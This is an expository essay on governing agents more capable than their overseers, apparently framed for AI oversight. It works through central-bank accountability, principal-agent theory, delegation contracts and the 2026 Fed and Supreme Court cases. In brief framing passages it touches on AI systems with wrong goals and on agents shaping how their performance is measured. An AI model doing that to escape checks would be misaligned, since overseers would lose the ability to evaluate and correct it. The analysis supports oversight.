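# Historical analogues for governing powerful actors whose judgment may exceed that of their overseers

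## The problem of overseeing a more capable agent

Legislatures, courts, presidents and regulators often have to supervise people who understand the work better than they do. A parliament lets a central bank set interest rates, a president relies on generals to run a war, and an aviation authority relies on a manufacturer's engineers to tell it whether an aircraft is safe. The supervisors remain answerable for results they could not have produced themselves. The same difficulty now arises with artificial intelligence (AI), because developers are building systems that outperform their human checkers on a growing range of tasks. The older cases are relevant to AI because people have long had to oversee more capable subordinates, with mixed success.

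A hearing in Washington on 14 July 2026 is a fair example. Kevin Warsh, who had become chairman of the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the US central bank) in May, presented the Fed's twice-yearly report to the House Financial Services Committee. In *Semiannual Monetary Policy Report to the Congress*, Warsh (2026) described the appearance as an obligation that keeps the Fed faithful to its mandate, meaning the written statement of what an agent is to achieve and may do. The Fed's mandate is full employment and stable prices. It had missed the price goal, and Warsh himself counted sixty-three months of inflation above target, according to the committee's *Full Committee Hosts Federal Reserve Chairman Warsh for Hearing*. When Representative Nydia Velázquez asked him whether he worked for President Trump, he answered, "We're an independent central bank," as reported by Mena (2026) in *Takeaways from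 Fed Chairman Kevin Warsh's first congressional testimony*. Fortune (2026) noted that he gave no signal of what the Fed would do next.

Suppose a member of that committee wanted to know whether the Fed was doing its job. According to the Hindustan Times' *Inflation, AI and more*, inflation rose from 2.4 percent in February to 4.2 percent in May, after war with Iran pushed up the price of oil, then fell to 3.5 percent in June after a ceasefire. French Hill, who chairs the committee, granted that inflation has many causes and that the Fed controls only one of them. To work out how much of that 3.5 percent was the Fed's fault, the member would need a credible account of how prices would have moved without the war, and many of the people best able to construct one work for the Fed.

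### Principals, agents and what stays hidden

The economist Stephen Ross wrote in 1973 that an agency relationship exists when one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, in some domain of decisions. The principal delegates the task and is entitled to the result. The agent may be a person, an organisation or, now, an AI system. The overseer is whoever checks and corrects the agent, either the principal or someone acting for it. For example, Congress is the Fed's principal, and Hill's committee does much of the oversight.

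When a car owner takes a rattling car to a garage, the owner is the principal and the mechanic is the agent. The bill lists four hours of labour, but the owner was at work that afternoon and cannot tell whether the mechanic worked four hours or two. This is *hidden action*, which is conduct of the agent that the overseer cannot observe. A camera in the workshop would solve this problem. The mechanic also replaced a brake disc. Even if the owner had watched the whole job, they could not have told whether the replacement was necessary, because only the mechanic had measured the old disc and knew whether it would have lasted another year. This is *hidden information*, which is facts the agent knows and the overseer does not.

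Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, drew this distinction and gave the doctor as the notorious example of hidden action. Patients go to doctors because doctors know more, so they cannot check whether the doctor was as diligent as possible. He also explained that judging by results does not fully solve the problem, because the outcome depends partly on what the agent did and partly on chance. If it depended on the agent alone, the principal could infer the agent's conduct from the result. In the Fed's case, the Iran war is the chance element, so the 3.5 percent figure is weak evidence of how well the Fed acted.

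Hidden information leaves the principal worse off even when the principal does everything right. Arrow's illustration is a monopoly utility (here the principal) that sells to light and heavy users and cannot tell which is which. In an invented numerical example, a small package is worth 10 above its cost to a light user and 14 to a heavy user, and a large package is worth 20 above its cost to a heavy user. A utility that could recognise its customers would charge light users a markup of 10 and heavy users a markup of 20. Since it cannot, a heavy user who faces a markup of 20 will buy the small package at a markup of 10 instead and gain 4. To sell the large package, the utility has to cut its markup to 16, which gives the heavy user the same gain. In Arrow's notation this gain is $V_H(x_L) - V_L(x_L)$, where $V$ is a customer's value above cost and $x_L$ is the small package. The utility can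 recover a little of it by making the small package slightly worse than it should be, which hurts light users less than it deters heavy ones. Arrow took such distortions to be typical of hidden-information problems. He also mentioned socialist factories, where managers have reason to conceal their full capacity because a planner who knew it would set a harder target.

The utility in this example is still relatively well off for an overseer. It knows what each kind of customer wants and how many there are of each, but not which kind a given customer is. A legislator overseeing a central banker may lack both the facts and the training to say which facts would matter. The standard models take that training for granted, since they assume the principal can set the best possible rule in advance. Arrow acknowledged how far practice departs from the theory. Medicine fits the model almost perfectly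 in other respects, yet doctors' fees do not depend on whether the patient recovers. He thought that ethics absorbed during training do much to govern doctors' conduct, backed by formal punishment and reputation. The models do not show how well such arrangements perform, so the evidence has to come from the historical record.

### Knowing, judging and holding power

The capability gap is how far the agent's knowledge and judgment on the task exceed the overseer's. Greater knowledge usually comes with better judgment, but not always, and the hearing and its aftermath contain good examples of both.

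Fed officials know more about monetary policy than most members of Congress, but it is harder to establish whether they judge better. At the July hearing, Representative Bill Huizenga recalled once asking then Treasury secretary Janet Yellen, herself a former Fed chair, and the Fed chairman at the time whether inflation was transitory. The two, sitting side by side, gave different answers. He could tell from this that the question was open, but not who was right. Two weeks after the hearing, the Fed's rate-setting committee voted 9 to 3 to leave its main rate between 3.5 and 3.75 percent, as Warsh (2026) announced in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*. The committee split even though all twelve voters were experts with broadly the same evidence.

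In August 2020 the Fed adopted a policy of letting inflation run moderately above 2 percent for a while after periods below it. Hill also argued that this decision, together with loose government spending and a slow response, caused the worst inflation since the 1980s. His account of the causes may be wrong, since he has his own politics and the pandemic was also under way. Even so, the best-informed body in the country can make a large mistake.

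Power is separate from the capability gap. The Fed holds assets of $6.7 trillion and can move markets by buying or selling them, and it would have that power even if its officials were incompetent. A general with the only troops near the capital is dangerous whether or not he is a good strategist. Political pressure on the Fed can also come from power rather than better judgment. According to Mena, Trump waged an aggressive campaign in 2025 to force interest rates down, and the pressure came from his office, whatever one thinks of his economics. The distinction matters because the remedies are different. An overseer short of facts can demand reports, and one who doubts the agent's judgment can get a second opinion or wait for a track record, but these remedies are of little use against an agent who can refuse to obey.

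### "What makes you boss?"

The political philosopher David Estlund argues that an agent's superior knowledge and judgment do not by themselves entitle it to decide. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the step from "I know what should be done" to "I am entitled to rule" the *expert/boss fallacy*.

Estlund does not deny that expertise exists. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at making them. His point is that a premise is missing. Medicine seems to supply it, since nobody would put a diagnosis to a vote, but he argues that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens never consented to their government, so political authority needs some other footing. (By authority he means the moral power to require or forbid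 things by command, which he keeps apart from brute power. Brute power is like a knife, which people can use well or badly.)

Getting from superior knowledge to a right to rule requires a further premise. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, published by Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund considered the obvious candidate, that whoever actually knows best may make and enforce the laws. On that principle, Catholics would have a right to rule everyone if Catholic doctrine were true. Worse, if they were powerful enough, only they would need to be satisfied that it was true. Putting economists in place of Catholics does not improve the argument. Estlund himself holds that a claim to expertise justifies authority only if a wide range of reasonable people, including people who are mistaken, could accept the claim.

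In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund argued that legitimate bosses could exist, but that "because I know best" was not a good enough justification. Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that it sounded a good deal better than "because there are more of us", and that the appeal to general acceptability came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. Caplan has a point about Estlund's positive theory, which has to exclude the crazy and the vicious from the circle of reasonable people and leaves the full list of exclusions open. But Estlund's objection still holds, because anyone who thinks knowledge confers a right to rule has to argue for it. And where the capability gap is wide, less capable people cannot verify that the agent knows best, so an agent who ruled on that ground would be vouching for its own judgment. Estlund opens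 his chapter with John Stuart Mill's remark that the wiser man has a claim to more weight, but "the difficulty is in ascertaining which of the two it is".

Under this argument, the overseer still chooses the ends. Hill is promoting the Price Stability Act, which would replace the Fed's two goals with stable prices alone. Skill at forecasting does not determine whether a country should accept some unemployment in exchange for lower inflation, because the answer depends on how much weight to give different people's interests. In his prepared remarks in the House Financial Services Committee's *Chairman Hill*, he described the Fed as an agent carrying out the directives of Congress and reserved major questions for Congress.

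Ends and means are harder to separate than this suggests. The 2020 decision to tolerate inflation a little above 2 percent looked like a choice of method to the Fed, but from Hill's position it looks rather like a change in the goal. A legislator choosing between one goal and two also needs to know the drawbacks of each option, and will probably ask the Fed. So Estlund's argument supports the overseer's right to choose, but the overseer may still lack the ability to choose well, and that ability matters on his own theory. He points out that if only fairness mattered, a coin toss would do as well as an election. He compares democracy to a jury, whose verdicts bind people even when they are wrong, but only because trials tend to reach the truth more often than chance would. An overseer who understood nothing of the agent's work would choose little better than a coin toss.

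### Testing a historical comparison

Several writers have applied cases like these to AI for different purposes. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) uses central banks, the Roman dictatorship and other institutions to test theories of governance. Other writers collect conquests and coups as precedents for disaster. Economists study the losses that disloyal agents cause, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) treats these losses as a counterpart of the harm from an AI system with the wrong goals. All of this work depends on analogy, and historical analogies have a poor reputation that is largely deserved.

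The best-known attempt to make the use of historical analogies more disciplined is *Thinking in Time* (1986), by the Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) summarises the procedure. Before asking what to do, officials write down what they know about the situation, what is unclear and what they merely presume. When somebody brings up a precedent, they list its similarities to the present case and its differences. May's rule of thumb was that anyone who could not find at least three of each needed to discuss the precedent further. The officials also ask what new evidence would change their presumptions. NASA's history office has turned much the same steps into a checklist. The book's leading example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers dropped comparisons with Suez and the Berlin blockade as unhelpful, but they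 took seriously the similarity between a surprise air strike on Cuba and Pearl Harbor, which helped turn Kennedy against an immediate attack. Donato adds that good use of history did not defuse the crisis by itself.

May's method can be applied to the comparison between a doctor and a central banker. Both are employed entirely for their superior knowledge, outsiders cannot see how carefully either one works, and luck affects the results of both. But a patient can refuse treatment or find another doctor, while a citizen cannot opt out of the national interest rate. Patients and doctors also mostly agree on what a good result is, whereas members of Congress disagree about whether the Fed should have one goal or two. Finally, a surgeon may operate on hundreds of people, which gives enough results to compare with another surgeon's, but the Fed has one economy, and nobody can rerun 2021 with a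 different interest rate. The comparison therefore passes May's test, but the last difference matters for anyone hoping to apply a method of checking surgeons to central banks.

Three likenesses and three differences is a minimal standard, and counting them doesn't show how much each one matters. One difference can outweigh ten likenesses if the mechanism depended on the feature that differs. Rost argues this way against easy comparisons with AI, because the familiar checks, in his view, all presuppose an overseer who can still evaluate the agent independently.

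The political scientist Alexander George observed that Neustadt and May warned against relying on a single analogy without explaining how to draw lessons from many. His own answer, described in *Knowledge for Statecraft* (George 1999), was "structured, focused comparison", which means asking the same questions about every case. The aim is to learn under which conditions a strategy tends to work or fail. George thought such findings were more useful to officials than broad statements of probability, though no substitute for judging the situation at hand.

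### Four questions for every case

The capability gap between overseer and agent can be graded roughly. Some overseers could do the work themselves if they had the time. Others could not, but can follow the reasoning once somebody explains it, or can at least recognise a bad result. Huizenga could not forecast inflation, but he was far from helpless, because he knew what to ask and noticed when two experts disagreed.

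The House committee that oversees the Fed can still observe its testimony, its votes and the official price figures. Government offices outside the Fed compile the consumer price index, so the Fed does not control that measure of its performance. But Warsh has called the index imperfect and has set up a task force on better data, whose findings go to the Fed's rate-setters before he presents them to the public. He may well be right about the index, but overseers still have reason to notice when an agent takes an interest in how its performance is measured.

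Congress can still rewrite the Fed's mandate, but that takes a majority and a lot of time. A formal power is less useful if using it would do more harm than the fault it is meant to correct. Advance notice is far more useful to an overseer than an explanation afterwards, and Warsh promised the committee good advance notice of any change in the Fed's holdings.

Oversight of a more capable agent can fail in several ways. The overseer may miss the problem, see it but lack the means to stop it, or have the means and not use them. Sometimes the agent is right and the overseer does the damage, which is the risk people have in mind when they object to presidents pressuring central banks. The evidence is skewed toward failures because official inquiries follow disasters, and hardly anyone investigates a year in which nothing went wrong.

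## Central banks: experts held to a published target

The usual case for keeping politicians away from interest rates is that even a well-informed finance minister who wanted exactly what voters wanted would produce too much inflation, because people would anticipate the temptation to inflate and protect themselves against it. Economists have raised this worry since the 1970s. It does not depend on central bankers knowing more than politicians, since a finance minister can hire the same economists and read the same forecasts.

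Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated the general problem, which economists call *time inconsistency*, with houses on a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built there, but once the houses exist it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. If the government announces that it will build no levees, everyone knows it will change its mind once the houses are up, so people build anyway and the army engineers then build the levees. The announcement fails even though nobody is ignorant or short-sighted, because breaking it will be sensible once the houses exist.

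### The inflation bias

Something similar happens with inflation. Firms and workers agree many wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If inflation turns out higher, labour is cheaper than planned, so firms hire more people and produce more. A government that wants more output therefore has a reason to promise low inflation and then break the promise once people have signed their contracts.

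Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, turned this into a game between a policymaker and the public. They wrote it in terms of unemployment, but it is a little easier to follow with output:

$$y = \bar{y} + b(\pi - \pi^e)$$

Here $y$ is output, $\bar{y}$ is its normal level, $\pi$ is inflation, $\pi^e$ is the inflation people expected, and $b$ is how strongly output responds to a surprise. The policymaker tries to minimise a loss:

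$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\pi^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(y - \bar{y} - k)^2$$

The ideal inflation rate is zero, $\lambda$ is the weight on output relative to inflation, and $k$ is how far above normal the policymaker would like output to be. The policymaker may have a good reason to want output above normal. Barro and Gordon point out that taxes and unemployment benefits tend to leave output below its efficient level.

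Take $\lambda = 0.5$, $b = 1$ and $k = 4$, with output in percent. Suppose everyone believes a promise of zero inflation. If the policymaker keeps the promise, output stays normal and the loss is 4. If the policymaker allows inflation of 1.33 percent instead, output rises 1.33 percent above normal and the loss drops to 2.67, so the policymaker will break the promise. But the public can do this calculation too, and will expect 1.33 percent. The policymaker's best choice is then 1.78 percent, and if the public expects 1.78 percent, the best choice rises to 1.93 percent. Expected and actual inflation settle at 2 percent, where the policymaker no longer gains by surprising anyone.

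The general result takes two lines. Minimising the loss while treating $\pi^e$ as fixed gives

$$\pi + \lambda b\,[\,b(\pi - \pi^e) - k\,] = 0$$

and since people are not fooled on average, $\pi^e = \pi$, which leaves $\pi = \lambda b k$. With the numbers above, that is 0.5 × 1 × 4 = 2 percent. Output is exactly where it would have been with stable prices, but the loss is now 6 instead of 4. This useless extra inflation is the *inflation bias*. The policymaker cannot cure it by simply behaving well, either. Once people expect 2 percent, delivering zero pushes output 2 percent below normal and raises the loss to 9.

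The policymaker in these models breaks promises in order to serve the public. Barro and Gordon assume that the policymaker's objectives match the public's, and Kydland and Prescott assume that the public understands the economy about as well as the policymaker does. The problem therefore involves no disloyalty or capability gap, only the lack of a way to make promises binding.

Chortareas and Miller (2006), in *The Walsh Contracts for Central Bankers Are Optimal After All!*, mention an objection to this account from the economists Alan Blinder and Bennett McCallum, who asked why a central banker would keep choosing the worse outcome when the public can see where it leads. One possible answer is that many central bankers don't. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, showed that a policymaker who deals with the public repeatedly can build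 a reputation that partly replaces a formal rule. Reputation works less well for someone who cares little about the future, as a minister facing an election next spring might. The inflation bias is probably best understood as a temptation that grows stronger as the policymaker's horizon gets shorter.

### A stricter banker, or a penalty

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed giving control of monetary policy to someone who dislikes inflation more than society does. Suppose society's weight on output is still 0.5, but it appoints a central banker whose weight is 0.2. The same formula now gives inflation of 0.8 percent instead of 2, with no change in average output, so society gains by appointing a banker whose goals differ from its own.

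This goes against the ordinary advice about delegation, which is to find somebody who wants what you want. It works because the public adjusts its expectations to the person in charge. But once people expect 0.8 percent inflation, a legislature with society's weights would like the banker to allow 1.6 percent and get some extra output. Its members will complain that interest rates are too high, and by those weights they will be right, even though the arrangement is working as they intended. Their complaints are therefore poor evidence that this kind of banker has failed.

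The stricter banker serves society less well after a supply shock. Suppose an oil shock would cut output by 3 percent after people have fixed their wages. Some extra inflation is then worth having, because it reduces the fall in output. A banker who weighs inflation and output as society does would add one point of inflation, and output would fall by 2 percent instead of 3. Rogoff's banker would add only half a point, and output would fall by 2.5 percent.

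The economist Carl Walsh instead proposed keeping a banker who shares society's preferences and penalizing them for inflation. Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, explains that the policymaker underestimates the true cost of faster money growth, so the penalty should make up the difference and otherwise leave the policymaker free to act. With a penalty of $t$ per point of inflation, the formula becomes $\pi = \lambda b k - t$, and setting $t = 2$ removes the bias. Because the penalty per point is the same at every level of inflation, it does not change how the banker responds to a shock.

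Suppose that supply shocks of 3 percent, up or down, are equally likely. The arrangements then compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Inflation with no shock | Inflation after a bad shock | Output after a bad shock | Average loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 2.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% below normal | 7.5 |
| Zero inflation whatever happens | 0% | 0% | 3.0% below normal | 6.25 |
| Rogoff's banker (weight 0.2) | 0.8% | 1.3% | 2.5% below normal | 6.0 |
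| Walsh's contract | 0% | 1.0% | 2.0% below normal | 5.5 |

If the shocks are twice as large, the rigid zero-inflation rule gives an average loss of 13, against 12 with no remedy. Because a completely inflexible banker can be worse than the original problem, Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

Walsh's contract performs much better than the alternatives, but setting the right penalty requires knowing the banker's own preferences. If the penalty of 2 is applied to a banker whose weight on output is 0.2, prices fall by 1.2 percent in a normal year. Walsh stresses that a penalty on inflation alone is optimal only if the banker shares society's view of the trade-off, and a candidate's real views on unemployment are hard to observe. Chortareas and Miller also note that people may take the job for its prestige and for what they can earn later, rather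 than for the salary, in which case they have little reason to respond to the contract.

Svensson (1997) showed in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* that an inflation target can have the same effect as the penalty. If the banker is told to aim for minus 2 percent, the bias brings inflation back up to zero. The loss from missing that target, $\tfrac{1}{2}(\pi + 2)^2$, expands to $\tfrac{1}{2}\pi^2 + 2\pi + 2$, and the middle term is Walsh's penalty. According to *Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty*, the contract does better when nobody is sure of the banker's preferences, because the uncertainty makes inflation more variable under a target. Real targets are also usually small positive numbers that the central bank is supposed to hit, so they follow the general idea of this literature more than its calculations.

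### Targets, letters and votes

New Zealand came closest to putting Walsh's contract into law. Under a 1964 statute, its central bank was supposed to promote growth, social welfare, trade, full employment and stable prices, so it could have defended almost any decision. The Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which both major parties supported, replaced these goals with price stability. The finance minister and the governor agreed on a target in writing and published it. The first target was inflation between 0 and 2 percent, measured by a consumer price index that the government's statistics department compiled. The governor alone was responsible for meeting the target and could be dismissed for failing to.

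The agreement also listed in advance the acceptable reasons for missing the target: changes in world prices for the country's exports and imports, changes in indirect taxes or government levies, a natural disaster, or a disease that killed a large part of the livestock. Walsh noticed that all of these are supply shocks, and in the model the best policy lets inflation move in response to such shocks. Listing the excuses beforehand is a good way to separate luck from judgment, because nobody yet knows which one the governor will need, though someone still has to estimate how much of a given year's inflation each event caused.

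Britain separates ends from means more firmly. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Bank sets interest rates and the Treasury defines the price stability the Bank must deliver, currently inflation of 2 percent. If inflation strays more than one point from the target, the governor must write an open letter to the chancellor of the exchequer explaining what happened, what the Bank is doing about it and how long it will take. The nine members of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee vote individually. The Bank publishes their votes with the minutes, and members give evidence to a House of Commons committee.

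The letter is a mild punishment, but it is useful because it makes the governor commit publicly to a diagnosis before the outcome is known. If the governor blames energy prices and predicts that inflation will be back to normal in a year, anyone can check a year later. The published votes also help by showing legislators when the experts disagree.

Most other central banks have more freedom than the Bank of England. Van 't Klooster (2025) notes in *Central Banks* that it is the only major central bank to receive its numerical target from the finance ministry. American law gives the Fed no guidance on what to do when its goals conflict, and the Fed chose both its 2 percent inflation target and the price index the target applies to.

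Walsh gave a good theoretical reason to worry about letting a central banker pick her own performance measure. By Rogoff's logic, a banker who dislikes inflation is better off, on her own terms, delegating to someone who dislikes it even more. That person would do the same, and so on until the job reaches a banker who puts no weight on unemployment. In the basic model, this happens however much society cares about jobs and however strongly interest rates affect them. Walsh thought this might help explain why central bankers were asking for narrower mandates. He concluded that the elected government should have a say in the target and that any change to it should be public.

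### When a legislature may delegate

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, tried to work out in his book *Unelected Power* when an elected government is entitled to hand over such power. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints his seven conditions. The legislature must be able to specify the goal. Society's preferences about that goal must be reasonably stable and concern a serious social cost. The government must have a real problem keeping its promises. The agency's tools should be reliable, and there must be outside experts who can judge how it uses them. The agency must not have to make big choices about values, or about who gains and who loses. The legislature must have the capacity to oversee the agency. Society must be able to reward the officials with esteem.

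Expertise is not on the list. Tucker does not accept it as a sufficient reason for independence, because experts can advise elected politicians, who then decide. He and Estlund reach similar conclusions from quite different starting points.

Tucker notes that the economic literature after Kydland and Prescott explains why sticking to a rule would be good but not why anyone would do it. His condition about esteem supplies a motive: central bankers want the respect of their peers and the public, and will get it by delivering what the legislature asked for. This is plausible for a central banker whose colleagues all read the same inflation figures. But it is a claim about professional culture, and Tucker admits that it depends on living in a society that honours such behaviour.

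Tucker also suggests that legislators, who know less than the central bankers they oversee, should set the bank's goal in law and leave the formula for setting interest rates to the bank, because people can only hold an agent to terms they understand. Legislatures could in theory write the formula into law too, but most such formulas depend on the *equilibrium real interest rate*, roughly the rate, after inflation, that neither speeds the economy up nor slows it down. Tucker doubts that legislators could explain this to anybody, though they could explain why low and stable inflation is good and why a public target helps. In a set of slides also titled *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2023) adds that a specific goal makes appointments less important, because politicians cannot then change the policy just by changing the people. This is nearly the opposite of Rogoff's remedy, which depends entirely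 on choosing the right person.

*Unelected Power* (2018), The American Interest's review of the book, says the conditions are demanding and that agencies may rarely meet them. It reports that Tucker himself concedes that legislatures hardly ever specify goals clearly. He regards stable money as the best candidate for meeting the conditions. Van 't Klooster doubts that even this passes, since central bankers fill in vague mandates themselves and their decisions have large effects on who gains and loses. An interest rate rise helps savers and hurts people with mortgages, however the mandate is worded.

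The objection applies more strongly to the Fed than to the Bank of England, because the Fed picks its own target and so chooses some of the ends. An elected government sets the Bank of England's target, and in doing so makes at least part of the judgment behind $\lambda$ itself.

A published target also suits some tasks much better than others. *Central Bank Independence* (Wilkins, 2026) contrasts monetary policy with preventing financial crises, which is also the job of many central banks. Inflation figures arrive frequently, so a central bank can explain its misses as they happen. Weaknesses in the banking system may take years to surface, and success often means averting a crisis, which nobody can observe.

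### Did independence lower inflation?

The best-known evidence is a 1993 comparison of rich countries by the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers. They found that countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no measurable harm to growth or employment. This roughly fits the inflation-bias model. The lack of harm fits Rogoff's version a bit less well, because in that version a stricter banker should make employment less stable when supply shocks are large.

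But the correlation could easily have another cause. A country whose voters hate inflation will tend to elect governments that keep it low, and those governments may also pass laws to protect the central bank. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of the 1920s and might well have had low inflation under almost any statute. Public support could also be part of the causal link, since Walsh expected that an independent bank would probably lose its independence if it cared only about prices.

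What happens after a reform is limited evidence of the reform's effect. Walsh observed that Canada and Britain adopted inflation targets without changing their central bank laws, while New Zealand introduced a target and greater independence together. If inflation then falls in all three countries, it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from legal changes, from the targets, or from conditions that all three shared.

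Binder (2018) tracked political pressure on central banks rather than their legal independence. On average, about ten percent of central banks faced such pressure, and it was associated with higher and more persistent inflation. This measure is closer to what people worry about, because a government can bully a bank that is independent on paper. But the finding is a correlation, and a government that has run out of money is likely both to pressure its central bank and to have inflation for other reasons.

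Independence doesn't guarantee good results. FinRegRag's *Central Bank Independence* makes this case against the Fed, whose securities holdings grew from about $800 billion in 2005 to $6.4 trillion in 2025, while consumer prices rose to about 1.7 times their 2005 level, or roughly 2.7 percent a year. The article argues that the Fed may have drifted into financing government debt without anyone ordering it to, and proposes legal limits that the Fed could exceed for long only with the approval of Congress. The figures don't establish the cause, since the same twenty years included a financial crisis and a pandemic. They do show that a central bank can be drawn into the government's problems even when it is protected from politicians' orders.

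There is fairly good evidence that political interference goes with higher inflation, but considerably weaker evidence that a statute alone will fix the problem.

### The inflation of 2021–22

The arrangements faced their hardest test after the pandemic, when British inflation rose above 11 percent in October 2022, more than nine points over the target. The Bank of England had at first treated the rise as temporary. According to Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review*, the Bank seriously underestimated the effect of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, probably because it relied too heavily on *anchored expectations*, the idea that households and firms would keep expecting low inflation whatever the current rate.

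The formal procedure worked as designed, and the governor wrote letters when inflation crossed the threshold. But readers could not tell from the letters whether the Bank had been unlucky or had made a mistake, because the Bank was explaining its own failure to meet the target.

In July 2023 the Bank of England's governing board, the Court of Directors, invited Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Fed, to lead an outside review of its forecasting. He and his assistant spent three weeks inside the Bank. With help from the Bank's own evaluation office, they held about 60 interviews, and Bernanke sat in on the meetings where the committee set interest rates. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) compared the Bank's record since 2015 with those of six other central banks and of outside forecasters in Britain. The Bank's forecasts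 had become much less accurate, but the others' had worsened to a similar degree. Bernanke concluded that unusually large errors were probably inevitable.

Comparing a forecaster's record with those of others seems to give lay overseers what they need. Legislators can read the comparison without understanding the models, and a forecaster who does no worse than six others facing the same war and pandemic has a decent defence.

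Comparing an agent with its peers filters out shared mistakes as well as shared bad luck. Central bankers read the same journals, use similar models and often trained in the same departments. If they all relied too much on inflation expectations staying anchored, they would all miss together and each would look average. Bernanke acknowledged that, to the extent that poor methods caused the errors, the deficiencies belonged to central banking in general and not to the Bank alone. The comparison can therefore show that the Bank was not unusually bad, but not that its judgment was sound.

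Bernanke criticized the tools much more harshly than the results. Important software was out of date. The main economic model, COMPASS, had significant shortcomings, and years of makeshift fixes had produced a system so unwieldy that staff struggled to run alternative scenarios or learn from past errors. They tended to make each forecast by slightly adjusting the last one, which can make forecasters slower to notice that the economy has changed. He recommended replacing or thoroughly overhauling COMPASS, and building future models that do not assume long-term expectations always stay anchored.

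A parliamentary committee would have had little chance of finding any of this by itself. Members could see the inflation rate, the votes and the letters, but assessing the Bank's software took an expert with inside access. The Bank chose that expert, Bernanke, who had spent eight years running one of the six central banks in his comparison. That doesn't make his findings wrong, and they were unflattering to the Bank, but a legislator might reasonably want a second opinion from outside the profession.

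Aikman and Barwell (2024), in *The Bernanke Review*, collected responses to Bernanke's review from economists who follow the Bank, one of whom called the review a huge missed opportunity. Hendry and Muellbauer (2024), in *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting*, welcomed it, called its language diplomatic, and said it exposed deep-seated failings, to which they would add more. These economists form the outside community of experts that Tucker's conditions require. In April 2024, the Bank promised to act on all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations and to report on its plans by the end of that year.

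### Bad luck or bad judgment

A lay committee would find it difficult to tell a good response to a shock from an overreaction. Suppose that, in the model, a banker under Walsh's contract produces inflation of 2 percent. She may have faced a shock of 6 percent and responded perfectly, or faced a shock of 3 percent and overreacted. Output ends up 4 percent below normal in the first case and only 1 percent below in the second, so a committee that knew the normal level of output could work out which had happened. But nobody observes normal output. Economists estimate it with models, and some of the most influential estimates come from the central bank.

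One of Bernanke's recommendations would partly separate the Bank's own errors from the effects of events it does not control. An inflation forecast rests on assumptions about things such as energy prices. After a miss, staff can rerun the forecast with the energy prices that actually occurred. Suppose the Bank forecasts 3 percent inflation and the outcome is 9 percent. If the forecast would have been 7 percent with the actual energy prices, energy accounts for four percentage points of the error. The other two need a different explanation, such as a faulty model or poor judgment by the committee.

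A legislator can follow that subtraction without being able to build the model. But the rerun may use the same model that was wrong in the first place. If that model understates how much energy prices feed into wages, it will attribute too little of the miss to energy and leave too much unexplained. If it overstates the effect, the Bank will look less at fault than it was. Several outside groups would therefore have to repeat the exercise with different models. Tucker's precepts would make that possible, because they require an independent agency to publish the data others need to evaluate its forecasts afterwards.

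## Dismissing or overruling central bankers

If several outside groups rerun a central bank's forecasts and agree that its judgment was poor, their finding changes nothing unless somebody can overrule the bank or replace the people who run it. But a president who wants cheap credit before an election can use the same power against a central bank that is doing its job well. Legislators have to write the rules for this power before they know how future presidents will use it.

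The power to dismiss central bankers also affects those who keep their jobs. A governor who expects to lose her job for raising interest rates may decide not to raise them. The overseer's threat then causes hidden action, because outsiders see her cautious vote but not the reason for it.

### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

The seven members of the Fed's Board of Governors serve fourteen-year terms. The president may remove a governor only "for cause", a term the Federal Reserve Act does not define. No president had tried to fire a governor before August 2025. On 20 August William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, published a letter accusing Governor Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud. He claimed that in 2021, the year before she joined the Fed, she had named two homes at once as her principal residence to get better mortgage terms. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's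 *Trump v. Cook* (2026), President Trump called for her resignation online less than half an hour later, and on 25 August he sent her a letter of dismissal. Cook denied the accusation and sued. A district court ordered that she remain in office while the case continued, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend the order.

Even the government's lawyers accepted that a disagreement about policy is not "cause", so a president who dislikes a governor's votes needs another reason to remove her. Lay people can check a mortgage form far more easily than they can judge a vote on interest rates. Personal misconduct is therefore a sensible ground for dismissing an expert, but a president could also easily use it as a pretext for removing a governor over her votes.

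### Two rulings on one day

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided Cook's case and that of Rebecca Slaughter, whom Trump had dismissed from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The FTC's statute allowed dismissal only for certain reasons, and Trump gave none of them, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the court still ruled for Trump in Slaughter's case, holding 6–3 that Congress may not restrict the president's power to dismiss FTC commissioners. The court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed such restrictions.

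Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote both majority opinions, argued in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president must be able to remove officials who exercise his power. In the passage Texas Standard quotes, Roberts says that only this keeps them accountable to the president, "and the President to the people." The argument is serious because voters who dislike what an agency does have no obvious person to punish if the president cannot dismiss its heads.

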